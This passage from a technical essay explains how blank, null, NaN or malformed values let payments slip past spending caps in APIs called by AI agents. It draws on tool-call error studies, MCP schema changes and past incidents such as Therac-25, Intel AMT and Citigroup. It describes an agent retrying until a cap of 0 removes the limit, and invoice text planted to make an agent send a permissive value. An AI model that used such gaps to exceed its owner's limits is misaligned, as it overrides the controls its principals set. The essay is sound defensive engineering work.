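  payee   text,
  amount  numeric,
  cap     numeric,
  CHECK (amount <= cap)
);
```

The last condition is a CHECK constraint, a rule that the database applies to every new row. Although it states which payments are acceptable, it rejects a row only if the condition is false. If `cap` is NULL, then `4000 <= NULL` is unknown, and the database accepts the $4,000 payment. By contrast, a query for payments `WHERE amount <= cap` returns only rows for which the condition is true, so it would leave this one out. The developer could run that query, not see the payment, and wrongly conclude that the constraint had stopped it.

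Negating the limit check with "not" helps in JavaScript but not in the PostgreSQL database. A stored procedure there might refuse a payment `IF NOT (amount <= cap)`. When `cap` is NULL, the comparison is unknown and so is its negation, so the procedure does not refuse the payment. The payment has to be inside a branch that runs only when `amount <= cap` is true.

NULLs get into these comparisons easily. If an account has no entry in a table of limits, a query that combines that table with the list of accounts produces a NULL for the missing limit. Oracle's database also treats an empty string as NULL. Declaring the `cap` column `NOT NULL` makes the database reject any row with a NULL cap. This fixes the example above, but a query that combines tables can still produce a NULL.

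Taking the smaller limit is also unreliable in databases. PostgreSQL's `LEAST(50, NULL)` ignores the NULL and returns 50, while MySQL's returns NULL. PostgreSQL also departs from the usual rule for NaN by treating it as greater than every other number, so that it can sort columns containing NaN. `4000 <= NaN` is therefore true in PostgreSQL, and an invoice that the same check would block in JavaScript gets paid.

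### Errors that nobody treats as a refusal

Several languages avoid part of the problem by raising an error when a conversion fails. The table compares their usual functions for converting text to a number that can have a fractional part.

| Text | JavaScript `Number` | Python `float` | Go `ParseFloat` | Java `parseDouble` | Rust `parse` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"fifty"` | NaN | error | error, with 0 | error | error |
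| `"NaN"` | NaN | NaN | NaN | NaN | NaN |
| `"1e999"` | infinity | infinity | error, with infinity | infinity | infinity |

A language that raises an error for "fifty" may still accept other malformed values. Python's `Decimal` type, which programmers often use for money, accepts "NaN" but raises an error when the program tests whether the value is larger or smaller than a number, as OpenSSF's last example shows. JavaScript's BigInt type, which holds large whole numbers, raises an error if the program tries to convert "fifty", null or a missing value, but under TC39's rules it still converts a blank to 0.

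BigInt is less strict in comparisons. Suppose the API holds the amount as a BigInt of 400,000 cents and compares it directly with a `cap` of `"49.50"`. JavaScript tries to convert the cap to a BigInt and fails, because a BigInt can't represent a fraction. The comparison then returns false instead of raising an error, so the payment passes the "refuse if greater" check.

An error protects the account only if the program responds by not paying. This Python code doesn't:

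```python
over_limit = False

try:
    over_limit = amount > min(50, float(cap))
except ValueError:
    log.warning("Could not read the cap")

if not over_limit:
    pay(payee, amount)
```

When `cap` is "fifty", `float` raises an error before the comparison runs. The program logs a warning, but `over_limit` is still False, so the payment of 4,000 dollars goes ahead. Engineers say that such a check fails open, meaning that it allows the action when it can't finish. Setting `over_limit` to True at the start would make the check fail closed, so that it refuses the payment if an error occurs. Removing the `try` and `except` lines would also prevent the payment, because the error would stop the function before it reached `pay`.

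Other languages return the error as a value, which is even easier to ignore. Go's `ParseFloat` returns a number and an error together. If the code discards the error, "fifty" becomes a limit of 0 and blocks the payment, but "1e999" becomes an infinite limit and allows it. Zod's `parse` raises an error, while its `safeParse` returns an object with a `success` field that the program has to check, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify. Code that skips this check and reads `cap` from the missing result may get `undefined`. Since `4000 > undefined` is false, the limit check then doesn't block the payment.

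A database update can leave the data unchanged without raising an error. Suppose the API subtracts the payment from the balance with an update that applies only `WHERE 4000 <= cap`. If `cap` is NULL, the database changes no rows but still reports that the command succeeded, with a row count of zero. A program that ignores the count could then instruct the bank to send the money.

A limit in a program's configuration can fail before any request arrives. Docker's *CVE-2026-12590* describes a flaw in body-parser, a JavaScript library that reads incoming requests for web servers and can limit their size. If the limit was NaN or text the library couldn't read, the library silently stopped checking sizes, and a server that relied on the limit would accept requests of any size. The corrected versions raise an error when the program sets up the library. The owner of the payment API could check the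 stored cap of 50 the same way at startup, but the agent's `cap` arrives with each request, so the API has to check it every time.

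## How agents come to send blank and malformed values

An agent's `cap` field can arrive blank or malformed because the model makes a mistake, the schema offers no suitable value, other software changes the value on its way to the API, or text the agent has read leads it to write an odd value. Better models would remove only some of these causes.

### Mistakes by the model

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, sorted the errors models make in tool calls into five types. They took 600 runs with correct calls from each of four models and altered every run in 15 ways, such as deleting a detail from the user's request or giving a field the wrong type in the tool's documentation. The table shows the lowest and highest error rates across all models and alterations, with examples from the payment API.

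| Type of error | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | no `payee` | 0.7–22.2% |
| Redundant information | a `cap` that nobody asked for | 0.2–12.5% |
| Invented field name | `max_price` instead of `cap` | 0–3.7% |
| Value that departs from the task | 400 for an invoice of 40 | 0.7–58.8% |
| Value that breaks the specification | "fifty" as the `cap` | 0–24.0% |

The kind of disturbance often mattered more than the choice of model. When the documentation gave a field the wrong type, each model broke the specification in 20.5% to 24% of its runs, compared with at most 7.3% under any other disturbance.

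When the request lacked a detail, 42% to 59% of runs contained a value that didn't match the task, but only 3% to 10% had missing information. The models usually filled the gap with a value of their own. Some of these errors were unavoidable, since a model could not always recover what the researchers had deleted. But *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents' failures, describes a 2024 experiment in which models also made up plausible values for missing parameters instead of asking the user.

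If the owner tells the bookkeeping agent to keep to "the usual limit", the agent is probably more likely to make up a number than to send a blank. A made-up `cap` of 100 does no harm if a request can only lower the stored limit.

Redundant information is closest to the blank-cap example, in which the agent filled in an optional field for no good reason. Xiong and colleagues mention models that limit the number of search results when the user didn't ask for a limit. They don't report how many of the unrequested values were blank. Agents do send blanks, though. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.0 / 2.5 Model Problems with Tool Calling*, a user shows a Gemini model sending a search tool an empty `query`. The search service rejected the call, but its error message was about a different field.

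Xiong and colleagues tested four models that are now old, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o mini. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) tested ten models, some of them much newer, with prompts designed to provoke bad calls. In 1,200 attempts, the models made 322 faulty calls, with faults such as an unknown tool, an undeclared or missing field, or a value of the wrong type. The type errors included 147 values such as "all of it" for an amount and 21 numbers in quotation marks. In JavaScript, converting "all of it" to a number gives NaN, which could pass a limit check.

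These rates describe models under pressure, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. They do suggest that size alone doesn't prevent errors. When the models had to write JSON without any constraint, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters erred in 55% of attempts and the 70-billion-parameter version in 57%.

Agents are also poor at noticing a bad argument after the call. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) intercepted an agent's first call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London. The agent then continued with the result of the altered call. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, 52.4% of the unaltered runs ended in error, compared with 74.5% of the altered ones. When the altered call ran without an error message, the increase was 44.7 percentage points, twice the overall increase.

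*More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found a similar pattern. Agents often recovered quickly after choosing the wrong tool, but after a bad parameter they tended to accept the response and continue. Larger models handled empty parameters much better but wrong values hardly better. This improvement helps agents finish their tasks, but it is less relevant to a spending cap, because a 4,000-dollar payment has already left the account by the time the agent reads the result.

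Benchmarks test for some of the same errors. *Phare* (2025), a safety benchmark, checks for missing, extra and wrongly inferred arguments, and tests unit conversions such as pounds to kilograms. *Gecko* (2026) examined 47 failures on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calls, and found that missing parameters and incorrect values were among the main errors in single-turn tasks. None of these studies reports how often models leave a limit-setting field blank. The rate could be one call in a hundred or one in a million, and it probably depends on the tool as much as on the model.

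### Strict schemas and nullable fields

Providers can prevent many malformed values by constraining the model's output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before it chooses each one, software can remove every option that would violate the schema. If the schema requires `cap` to be a number, the model can't write "fifty" or an empty string there.

But the model still has to write something. If the schema requires `cap` and the owner has set no special limit, the model has to make up a number, which might be 50, 0 or 4,000. A developer can avoid this by making the field nullable, which means that it accepts null as well as a number:

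```json
"cap": {"type": ["number", "null"], "minimum": 0, "maximum": 50}
```

In JSON Schema, the `minimum` and `maximum` keywords apply only to numbers, so null passes both checks. An agent that has no limit to send can therefore send null with every ordinary payment.

When OpenAI's strict mode launched in 2024, developers had to list every field as required and mark optional fields by allowing null in them. Under a rule like that, null becomes the most common value in an optional field.

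One advantage of this is that a developer who handles null badly will probably find out in the first test, whereas a rare blank might not turn up for months. The danger is in code written for other callers, which leave the field out when they have no value for it. If the API's owner tested only requests with no `cap` and then connects an agent whose schema requires one, every payment runs code that nobody has tested. If that code turns null into a 0 that means "unlimited", every payment is exempt from the cap.

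Constraining the output reduces errors. In Iyer's tests, models invented a tool 34 times when they wrote JSON freely and 3 times when they used an interface that enforces a schema. Claude Opus 4.8 made no errors in the calls it sent through the stricter interface, although it declined to make a call in 70% of attempts.

The smallest Llama model did much worse, with errors in 73% of its calls through the same interface. The 3 invented tools also came from small models, and a properly constrained model could not have named a tool that wasn't on its list. So an interface described as "schema-enforced" may only make the right format more likely, and a developer should test whether it enforces the schema before relying on it.

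Even enforced constraints on a model's output don't guarantee correct values. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) tested models that write code to call web APIs and found that argument values were still often wrong when the output was constrained. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) separates "interface misuse", where a call violates the schema, from "semantic misuse", where a valid call doesn't serve the task. A blank `cap` is interface misuse if the schema requires a number. If the developer defined the field as text, perhaps to accept numbers sent in quotation marks, the same blank is valid unless the schema includes a pattern that excludes it.

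Leaving the schema out is worse. Gurram's harness listed the tools' names and descriptions without their fields, and showed the expected format with the placeholder `{"param": "value"}`. Some models copied `param` into their calls as a field name, and others wrote `duration` where the tool expected `duration_minutes`. An API that ignores unknown fields would treat such a call as if the agent had left the value out.

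### Changes on the way to the API

The model may write a good value that never reaches the API. The software in between has to handle differences between providers, including how they represent a call with no arguments. Some send an empty object, `{}`, while others send null or omit the arguments.

*fix(ai, ai-openai): normalize null tool input to empty object* (AlemTuzlak, 2026) addresses a bug in TanStack AI, a JavaScript library. When a model called a tool with null as its input, the validator rejected the call and the agent stopped without an error message. The proposed fix converts null and any other non-object input to `{}` in four places in the code.

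Substituting `{}` is reasonable for a tool with no fields, and mostly harmless for `pay_invoice`, which would reject it because `payee` and `amount` are missing. But a tool whose fields are all optional would accept it. A reviewer, jazhang00, objected for this reason when Ja-Crispy (2026) proposed replacing malformed arguments with an empty object in Google's Agent Development Kit. Suppose the bookkeeping agent wants to cancel the scheduled payments to Hill Stationery, but a missing bracket makes its JSON unreadable. The harness substitutes `{}`, and the API receives a valid cancellation request with no `payee`, which it may treat as a request to cancel all scheduled payments.

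Ja-Crispy agreed with the objection. Google's kit has since adopted a parser that tries strict JSON first, then repairs only arguments that are complete but in slightly wrong notation. This is much safer than substituting an empty object, because it keeps the agent's values.

Other programs change individual values. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source agents that operate screens with clicks and typing. In ten of the 40 agents, an adapter (code that translates the model's call into an action) changed what the call meant. One agent asked to scroll by 200 pixels, but the adapter silently used a system value of 500. Another adapter forwarded a placeholder as the text to type. A third expanded a short search query into irrelevant text.

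These agents don't call payment APIs. The researchers also searched all 40 programs for each fault they had found in any one of them, so the counts measure how widespread the faults are rather than how often they occur. But an adapter that replaces 200 with 500 could as easily replace a `cap` of 30 with a default of 50. The model's record would still show 30, so neither the agent nor a person reading its transcript would see the difference.

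Software can also substitute a default for the model's entire answer. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system that approves or rejects waybills, the records that accompany shipments. When a request to the model failed or returned something other than JSON, the software recorded "default-pass". In one experiment, every request to the model failed with a server error, so the software approved every case the model should have judged. The researchers at first mistook this for evidence that adding the model made little difference to the results.

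Tool results can also change on their way back to the agent. LiteLLM's *Message Sanitization for Tool Calling for anthropic models* documents an option that inserts a dummy result when a tool call's real result is missing, so that the provider doesn't reject the conversation. But if the missing result was the confirmation of a 40-dollar payment, the agent has no reliable record of it and might pay again. Each payment is under 50 dollars, so only the daily cap would limit the repeats.

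### Text that the agent has read

An agent may also write a bad value because of something in its input. An invoice might say "no limit applies to this account", meaning the customer's credit with the stationer, and the agent might write "none" in `cap`. Someone who wanted a large payment to go through could include a similar phrase on purpose. Iyer's prompts included both imitations of planted instructions and ambiguous requests, but the results don't show how many of the 322 bad calls came from each.

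Strict output stops an agent from writing "none" in a numeric field, but not from writing null if the schema allows it. Schema designers should therefore assume that an agent will at some point send the most permissive value the schema accepts.

### Tools that change after approval

The schema an owner approved may no longer be in use a month later. MCP servers release new versions often, and a server can announce a changed list of tools mid-session. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its main tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added `shell`, a parameter that sets which program interprets the command. Old calls still worked, so the change was backward compatible in the usual sense, but it let the agent choose the interpreter.

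The same could happen to a cap. Suppose the owner approved a version of `pay_invoice` that required a `cap` between 0 and 50, and the next release also accepts null. Every earlier call remains valid, but the owner's approval now covers a value the owner never considered, and the API behind the tool may treat null as "unlimited".

Ameur and colleagues propose that an approval should survive an update only if the new schema admits no new values in the fields that matter. To compare two schemas, they first work out the effective value of each field in a call:

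1. If the call contains a value, that value counts. Null and an empty string are both values.
2. If the field is missing and the schema declares a default, the default counts.
3. If the field is missing and there is no declared default, the result is a special marker for "server decides".

This distinguishes missing, null and empty values, so an owner's policy can, for instance, accept a missing `cap` but reject a null one. It also explains why making a field optional can widen an approval, because requests can now omit a field that always had a value, which leaves the decision to the server.

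When a server publishes a new schema, the program that mediates the agent's calls compares the effective values possible under the old and new versions. It suspends the tool if a field becomes optional, starts to accept null, gets a new default or accepts a wider range. It also suspends the tool if the schema adds a field, drops a required one or starts to allow undeclared ones. The owner can then approve the new version, tighten the policy or reject the change. A change that only narrows the schema takes effect without the owner's approval, even if some old calls stop working.

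Ameur and colleagues tested the rule on 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They found 1,197 changes to tools' input schemas between consecutive releases. Of these, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those widened at least one field or let the tool accept undeclared fields. Among the compatible changes, 45 made a field optional and 21 let a field accept null.

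Many of the 412 were probably harmless. The researchers judged that at least 76 added or widened an argument that carries authority, meaning one whose value decides what the tool acts on, where data goes, on whose behalf it acts or how a command runs. A spending cap doesn't clearly fit that definition. Ameur and colleagues also count filters as harmless, but a blank filter in a deletion can match every record. The rule's default setting is therefore better for a payment API, because it treats every field as important unless the owner's software has marked it otherwise.

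The table compares the default setting with simpler rules on tools that existed in both releases.

| When the owner has to approve again | Approvals | Compatible widenings let through |
|---|---|---|
| any change to the tool's definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| any change to its input schema | 1,197 | 0 |
| old calls may stop working | 617 | 412 |
| SchemaCaps, default setting | 645 | 0 |

SchemaCaps thus catches every widening by asking only 28 more questions than the compatibility rule, but its total of 645 is still a lot. In the sampled releases, 605 of the questions came from 15 third-party servers, or about two a month per server. An owner who uses five of them would get about ten a month, often in bursts, because one release can change dozens of tools. Ameur and colleagues concede that people may start approving without reading. Guessing from a field's name whether it matters would cut the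 number of questions to 413, but in their check that method found at most 60% of the fields that carried authority.

The study doesn't show how common these changes are across all MCP servers. Its sample consists of official servers and the most downloaded third-party ones, and most of the 84 changes that the name-based method flagged came from two packages. In the attack demonstration, a script played the agent and obeyed a planted instruction every time, so the demonstration shows that the rule can block a bad call but not how often a real model would make one. An earlier version of the rule also missed 27 widenings in the researchers' own benchmark, mostly cases where a required field or one with a default had disappeared. The researchers have since fixed this.

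Most current software lacks such a check. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight clients, software kits and scanners, and found none that requests approval again when an approved tool's schema widens. They could not determine what Claude Desktop and Cursor do. The editor VS Code ties approvals to the tool's name, so they remain valid when its fields change.

A server can also change what a missing field means without changing the schema, or send a call to a different version from the one the agent saw. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, demonstrate this with GitHub's MCP server. Versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 both let an agent create a repository by giving only a name, but 1.3.0 makes the repository public and 1.4.0 makes it private. If the agent writes its request for 1.4.0 and the operator then rolls back to 1.3.0, the same request creates a public repository.

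Kim and Kang also changed a tool's default while a call from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was waiting for permission. All 12 such calls took effect under the new default. A rule that compares schemas can't detect a default that exists only in the server's code. In the GitHub case, explicitly setting `private: true` gave the same result in both versions. Likewise, an agent that sends a `cap` of 30 is less exposed to a changed default than one that leaves the field out.

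### How agents differ from other callers

People and ordinary scripts also send blank values. None of these studies compares agents' error rates with those of people or scripts, so the case for treating agents differently rests mostly on how each kind of caller works.

A person paying invoices on a web page might send a few requests an hour, and the page can stop them from typing letters in a number box. A script can send thousands, but it builds every request the same way. If it sends a blank `cap` whenever the owner sets no limit, it does so from the first day, so the developer has a good chance of finding the problem in testing.

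An agent can make as many API calls as a script without behaving as consistently. Suppose it sends a blank value in one of every 1,000 calls. A test of 100 calls would have about a 90% chance of missing the problem, but at 1,000 calls a day, the API would receive an average of one blank a day. A new model, a longer prompt or an unusual invoice could change that rate even if the developer's code stayed the same.

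Retries increase the number of blank and malformed values that agents send. Shao and colleagues found that 26 of the 40 programs they studied let an agent repeat an action that was making no progress. If the API has refused a request, repeating it unchanged mostly wastes money, since the API will refuse it again. The risk is greater when the agent changes something each time, as it should if the error message is useful.

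If only the coercion error in the faulty payment API is repaired, a `cap` of 0 still removes the limit. The agent tries to pay the 4,000-dollar invoice with an empty string in `cap`, and the API replies that `cap` must be a number. The agent tries null and gets the same reply. It then tries 0, which is a number, and the API pays the invoice.

The agent can do this without bad intentions. It is correcting its call in response to an error, as Claude normally does two or three times before giving up. A person might also find the zero, but many would stop and ask somebody after the second refusal. An ordinary script would normally log the error and wait for a programmer.

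## Recorded failures caused by blank or unchecked input

The faulty payment API is invented, but its errors have real counterparts, some decades older than AI agents. In some cases, an unexpected value caused the software to skip a check or pass it by accident. In others, nobody had written the check. Reports often describe both kinds of failure as "improper input validation", but they need different repairs. A developer can use a few lines of code to fix a check that mishandles blanks, but when a limit is missing, somebody has to decide what it should be.

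### A counter that wrapped to zero

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that relied largely on software for safety. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) counts six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. The January 1987 overdose, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, was caused by a zero value in the software that no one had entered.

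Before a treatment, the operator lined up the patient using a light, then pressed a "set" button to move the machine's parts into position for the beam. The software was supposed to keep the beam off until the upper collimator, one of the parts that shape the beam, was in place. It checked the collimator only when a variable called Class3 was not 0. When Class3 was 0, the program treated the settings as consistent and skipped the check.

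While the machine waited, a setup routine ran several hundred times, adding 1 to the variable Class3 on each pass. This was supposed to keep the value above zero, but Class3 was a single byte, whose maximum value is 255, so it returned to 0 on every 256th pass. The operator pressed "set" at one of those moments. The program skipped the collimator check, recorded no fault and turned on a highly concentrated beam at full energy. Leveson and Turner report that the manufacturer corrected this by giving Class3 a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding to it.

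Validating the operator's input would not have helped, because the operator had entered nothing wrong. Testing could easily have missed the fault too. If the button is equally likely to be pressed on any pass, the press coincides with the zero about once in 256 attempts, so a test of 100 attempts would miss the fault about two times in three.

The Therac-20, an earlier model, shared some of the Therac-25's software, including a different bug that had caused two fatal Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, Texas. On the Therac-20, that bug only blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, because separate hardware prevented the beam from turning on. Leveson and Turner conclude that looking for individual bugs does not make a system safe. The payment API's nearest equivalent to that hardware is a separate check against the owner's stored cap.

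### Empty passwords and empty responses

LDAP (Lightweight Directory Access Protocol) is a standard that lets programs look up accounts in an organisation's central directory. Many programs also use it to check passwords. A mail server, for instance, may try to log in to the directory with the name and password a user typed, and let the user in if the directory reports success.

A mail server may check a user's password by trying it on an LDAP directory and treating a successful login as proof that the password was right. Under *RFC 4513* (Harrison, 2006), the standard for LDAP logins, a login with a name and an empty password is a request for "unauthenticated" access. A directory server that allows such requests reports success without checking a password and gives the session the rights of an anonymous visitor. This exposes very little in the directory, since anonymous visitors can usually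 see only public entries, but the mail server opens the mailbox of whoever's name the user typed.

A 2003 message on the mailing list of OpenLDAP, an open-source directory project, reported that many products on sale had this flaw, as did the sample code in a textbook. The writer argued that servers had to refuse these logins, because fixing the client programs would never stop programmers from writing new ones with the same mistake. Ping Identity, which makes directory software, also blames the original rule for many security problems.

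The 2006 standard recommends, but does not require, that client programs reject an empty password in a login form and that servers refuse unauthenticated logins by default. Apache Directory's *Unauthenticated Authentication* describes refusal as servers' current default. Like Railway's decision to apply its 48-hour delay to every caller, this change protects even users of a badly written client.

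Intel's Active Management Technology (AMT) lets an administrator control a computer over a network, even when the computer is switched off. In February 2017, researchers at the security company Embedi discovered that AMT accepted an empty answer as proof that the caller knew the password. The flaw is listed as CVE-2017-5689 in CVE, a catalogue of disclosed security flaws.

According to Embedi's *Silent Bob is Silent* (2017), Intel's Active Management Technology (AMT) calculated the response it expected and compared it with the caller's. The code set the number of characters to compare from the length of the caller's response, when it should have used the length of the response AMT had calculated. When the caller's response was empty, the code compared no characters, found no difference and reported a match.

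Tenable's *Rediscovering the Intel AMT Vulnerability* independently confirms the flaw. The researchers found that AMT also accepted a response containing only part of the correct value. They tried this because they had already reported a flaw in another product that let the caller control the length of the comparison.

The caller's data determined how strictly AMT checked the caller. The payment API has a similar fault when a `cap` in the request replaces the owner's 50-dollar limit. Requiring a full-length response would have fixed AMT, but making the response a required field would not have, since an empty response is still present. The AMT failure was not a coercion failure, because no software converted the empty response into another value.

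### Citigroup's 444-billion-dollar order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading company wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth 58 million dollars. The order form had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about 7,684 dollars, so the software created a basket of 349 orders worth 444 billion dollars, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

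A type check would have accepted 58 million, which is a valid number in either field. The trader did check the total, but a missing price hid the mistake. One part of the screen calculated the basket's value by multiplying the number of units by the index price, which normally came from an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which the trader took for the expected figure. Other parts of the same screen showed the correct total.

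The system then displayed 711 warnings in a single box, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled. Some concerned hard limits, which traders couldn't override. Most concerned soft limits, and the trader overrode all of those with one click. A soft limit of 100 million dollars on the whole basket had also triggered, but its warning gave no total because the price was missing. A final box showed the value of the remaining orders, about 196 billion dollars, and the trader clicked "OK".

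By then, the hard limits had stopped 58 orders worth 248 billion dollars. They capped each order at 2 billion dollars or 200 million shares. The remaining 291 orders averaged less than 0.7 billion dollars, so each could pass even though their total was more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on the value of a whole basket since 2013, but the London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have prevented the incident.

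Further controls in the trading system blocked seven orders and suspended 242 more. The system also spread the sales over the day, which gave the trader time to cancel the rest after 14 minutes. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. The FCA fined the company £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a separate penalty of £33.9 million.

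The controls stopped most of a very large mistake, but a limit on each order can't replace a limit on the total. For the same reason, the payment API needs a daily cap as well as a cap on single payments. Within two weeks, Citigroup had reduced the limit per order to 250 million dollars and added a basket limit of 4 billion. The new basket limit would have stopped this order, but it would still allow one about 69 times the size of the intended trade. A trading desk that sometimes places very large orders may need that much room, but the owner of the bookkeeping agent can set a cap much closer to an ordinary invoice.

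### A text check that accepted a list

n8n is a platform for building automated workflows that connect different services. Its users can include small JavaScript expressions in a workflow, and n8n runs these on its server. To stop an expression from taking over the server, a function compared the names it used with a list of forbidden ones.

Staicu (2026), in *CVE-2026-25049 Expression Escape Vulnerability Leading to RCE in n8n*, explains why this failed. The function's author had declared in TypeScript that each name would be text, but TypeScript checks such declarations only when a developer compiles the program, so nothing enforced the rule while n8n was running. An expression could supply a list instead. Because a list never equals text, the function found no match among the forbidden names and allowed it. Later code converted the list into text, which could be one of the forbidden names.

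This was a true coercion failure because n8n converted the list after its check, so the check and the later code worked with different values. The payment API, by contrast, converts a blank before its check.

The function also rejected only input known to be bad, like the rule "refuse if the amount is greater than the limit". A function that accepted only approved names would have rejected the list. That might be impractical for a platform whose users invent their own names, but n8n could still require text. According to Staicu, whose employer Endor Labs was among those that discovered the flaw, the repaired function checks the input's type while the program runs.

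OSV's *n8n Has an Expression Escape Vulnerability Leading to RCE* (2026) confirms the CVE number and lists versions 1.123.17 and 2.5.2 as fixed. The subtitle of Staicu's article describes the flaw as exploitable without logging in, but the article's summary contradicts this. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25049* (2026), the official record, limits exploitation to logged-in users with permission to create or change workflows. The record listed no known exploitation on 5 February, the day after publication.

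The February flaw bypassed an earlier fix. Fatih Çelik, who had reported the original flaw, wrote in his technical analysis that the two "could be considered the same vulnerability", according to The Hacker News (2026). In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65591* (2026) listed another way to bypass the expression checks, along with new fixes. The type check was necessary, but filtering expressions by name has proved hard to get right.

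### Payment software for agents with missing checks

In June 2026, GitLab added an entry to its security advisory database for cardano402, an MCP server that lets agents make payments on the Cardano blockchain. *GHSA-rp72-5v5q-2446* (2026) lists missing spending limits as one of three gaps that could lead to unauthorised payments when people used the package as intended. Version 0.1.2 fixed these gaps.

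A well-formed request could also have caused this failure. If an agent had requested $4,000 of cryptocurrency, the server would have had no limit to check the amount against. Strict validation would have confirmed only that 4,000 was a number, and the server would have sent the payment.

The mpp library, which lets programs written in Elixir accept payments, was missing a check on a transaction's gas limit. Some blockchains charge a fee, called gas, for the computing work in each transaction, and the sender sets a gas limit, the most work the transaction may use. mpp can be configured so that the server pays this fee for its clients. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation reports that in this configuration, mpp signed and sent a client's transaction without checking that its gas limit was high enough for the payment to finish.

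If the limit was slightly too low, the transaction failed partway through. The client paid nothing, but the blockchain still charged the server's wallet for the work. Enough such requests would empty the wallet, leaving the server unable to pay fees for legitimate clients. One mode of the library simulated the payment first, but the simulation left out the gas limit, so it could succeed when the real transaction would fail. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.0 until 0.6.0.

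The harmful gas value was too small, so a maximum would not have blocked it. The field also needed a minimum, which depends on what the transaction does. mpp shows that a client's number can cost the server money without exceeding any cap, but it isn't an example of a blank or malformed value removing a cap.

### Uneven permissions in grackle

grackle is a set of programs for running agents and managing their tasks. GitLab's *GHSA-f9ff-5x35-7gfw* (2026) describes its MCP server, which is supposed to confine each agent to its own part of the work. Every tool had to make this check for itself, and several tools that change data left it out. The programs behind the server made no such check. They accepted any request that came with the server's own key, which had full access, whichever agent had asked. An agent that misbehaved or followed a planted instruction could therefore change tasks that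 belonged to others.

An earlier entry, GitLab's *GHSA-647h-p824-99w7* (2026), reports a similar omission in two search tools. The tools returned information from any workspace an agent named in its request, without checking whether the agent belonged to it. The gym's cancel operation had the same flaw.

These were mostly missing checks, but one detail looks more like a blank value being treated as "all". Each agent's access token normally names a workspace. OffSeq's *GHSA-f9ff-5x35-7gfw*, a partly machine-written digest of the advisory, reports that a token with no workspace could read the tasks in every workspace. The recommended fix is to give such a token access to no workspace, and to make the check once, in the code that all calls pass through, so that developers can't forget it when they add a tool. As of 12 July 2026, GitLab's entry listed no fixed version.

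Another grackle program, PowerLine, comes closest to the blank-cap example. PowerLine starts agent sessions, and its operator can set a secret token that callers must supply. According to GitLab's *GHSA-xq7h-vwjp-5vrh* (2026), the token defaulted to an empty string, and the code turned on authentication only if the token was not empty. If the operator forgot to set a token, the server let in anyone who could reach it, though by default only programs on the same machine could reach it. PowerLine logged a warning that authentication was off but still started.

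This closely resembles LiteLLM's `if config.max_budget`, which skips the comparison when the budget is 0. In both programs, one value is both the setting and the switch that turns the check on. GitLab lists PowerLine 0.70.1 as fixed. The blank value came from the operator's configuration, and no agent had to send anything unusual.

The MCP server for Contentful, a service that stores website content, let an agent's values override the server's settings. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Contentful/Mcp-Tools package* (2026) describes two tools that let the model supply the network address to contact. The server merged this address into its connection settings, then sent its own access token there. As with AMT and the faulty `cap` field, the server let a caller supply a value it should have taken from its own records.

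### CWE categories and OWASP lists

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues the kinds of mistakes that lead to security flaws. Five of its entries cover most of the failures discussed so far. CWE-1287 covers input of the wrong type, CWE-1284 covers quantities that a program fails to validate, and CWE-230 covers fields whose value is missing. CWE-602 covers limits that a server relies on the client to enforce, such as the gym website's booking window. CWE-636 covers software that fails open.

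The table lists the entries that the published advisories use, except in the four cases marked "closest fit", where it lists the entry that best matches the description.

| Case | Was there a check? | What got past | CWE entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | yes | a counter that had returned to 0 | 190, integer overflow (closest fit) |
| LDAP logins | yes | an empty password | 230, missing values (closest fit) |
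| Intel AMT | yes | an empty response | 187, partial comparison (closest fit) |
| Citigroup | only for single orders | a value typed as a quantity | 1284, quantity (closest fit) |
| n8n | yes | a list instead of text | 913, control of code resources |
| PowerLine | only if a token was set | any caller | 306, missing authentication |
| mpp | no | a gas limit that was too low | 1284, quantity |
| cardano402 | no | a payment of any size | 770, no limits; 862, missing authorisation |
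| grackle's MCP server | in some tools | requests about other agents' tasks | 862, missing authorisation; 639, caller-controlled key |

Only the n8n case is strictly a coercion failure, because the software converted a value from one type to another and the conversion defeated the check. In the Therac-25, LDAP and PowerLine cases, a zero or a blank had a special meaning, which is the third error in the faulty payment API. In the AMT case, the caller controlled the comparison.

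The official entries often describe the result of a flaw rather than its cause. n8n's flaw is classified as a problem with control over code, although a missing type check caused it. PowerLine's is classified as missing authentication, although an empty string turned off the program's existing authentication. A search for CWE-1287 or CWE-230 would miss both, so a count based on these labels would probably underestimate how often blank and mistyped values cause security flaws.

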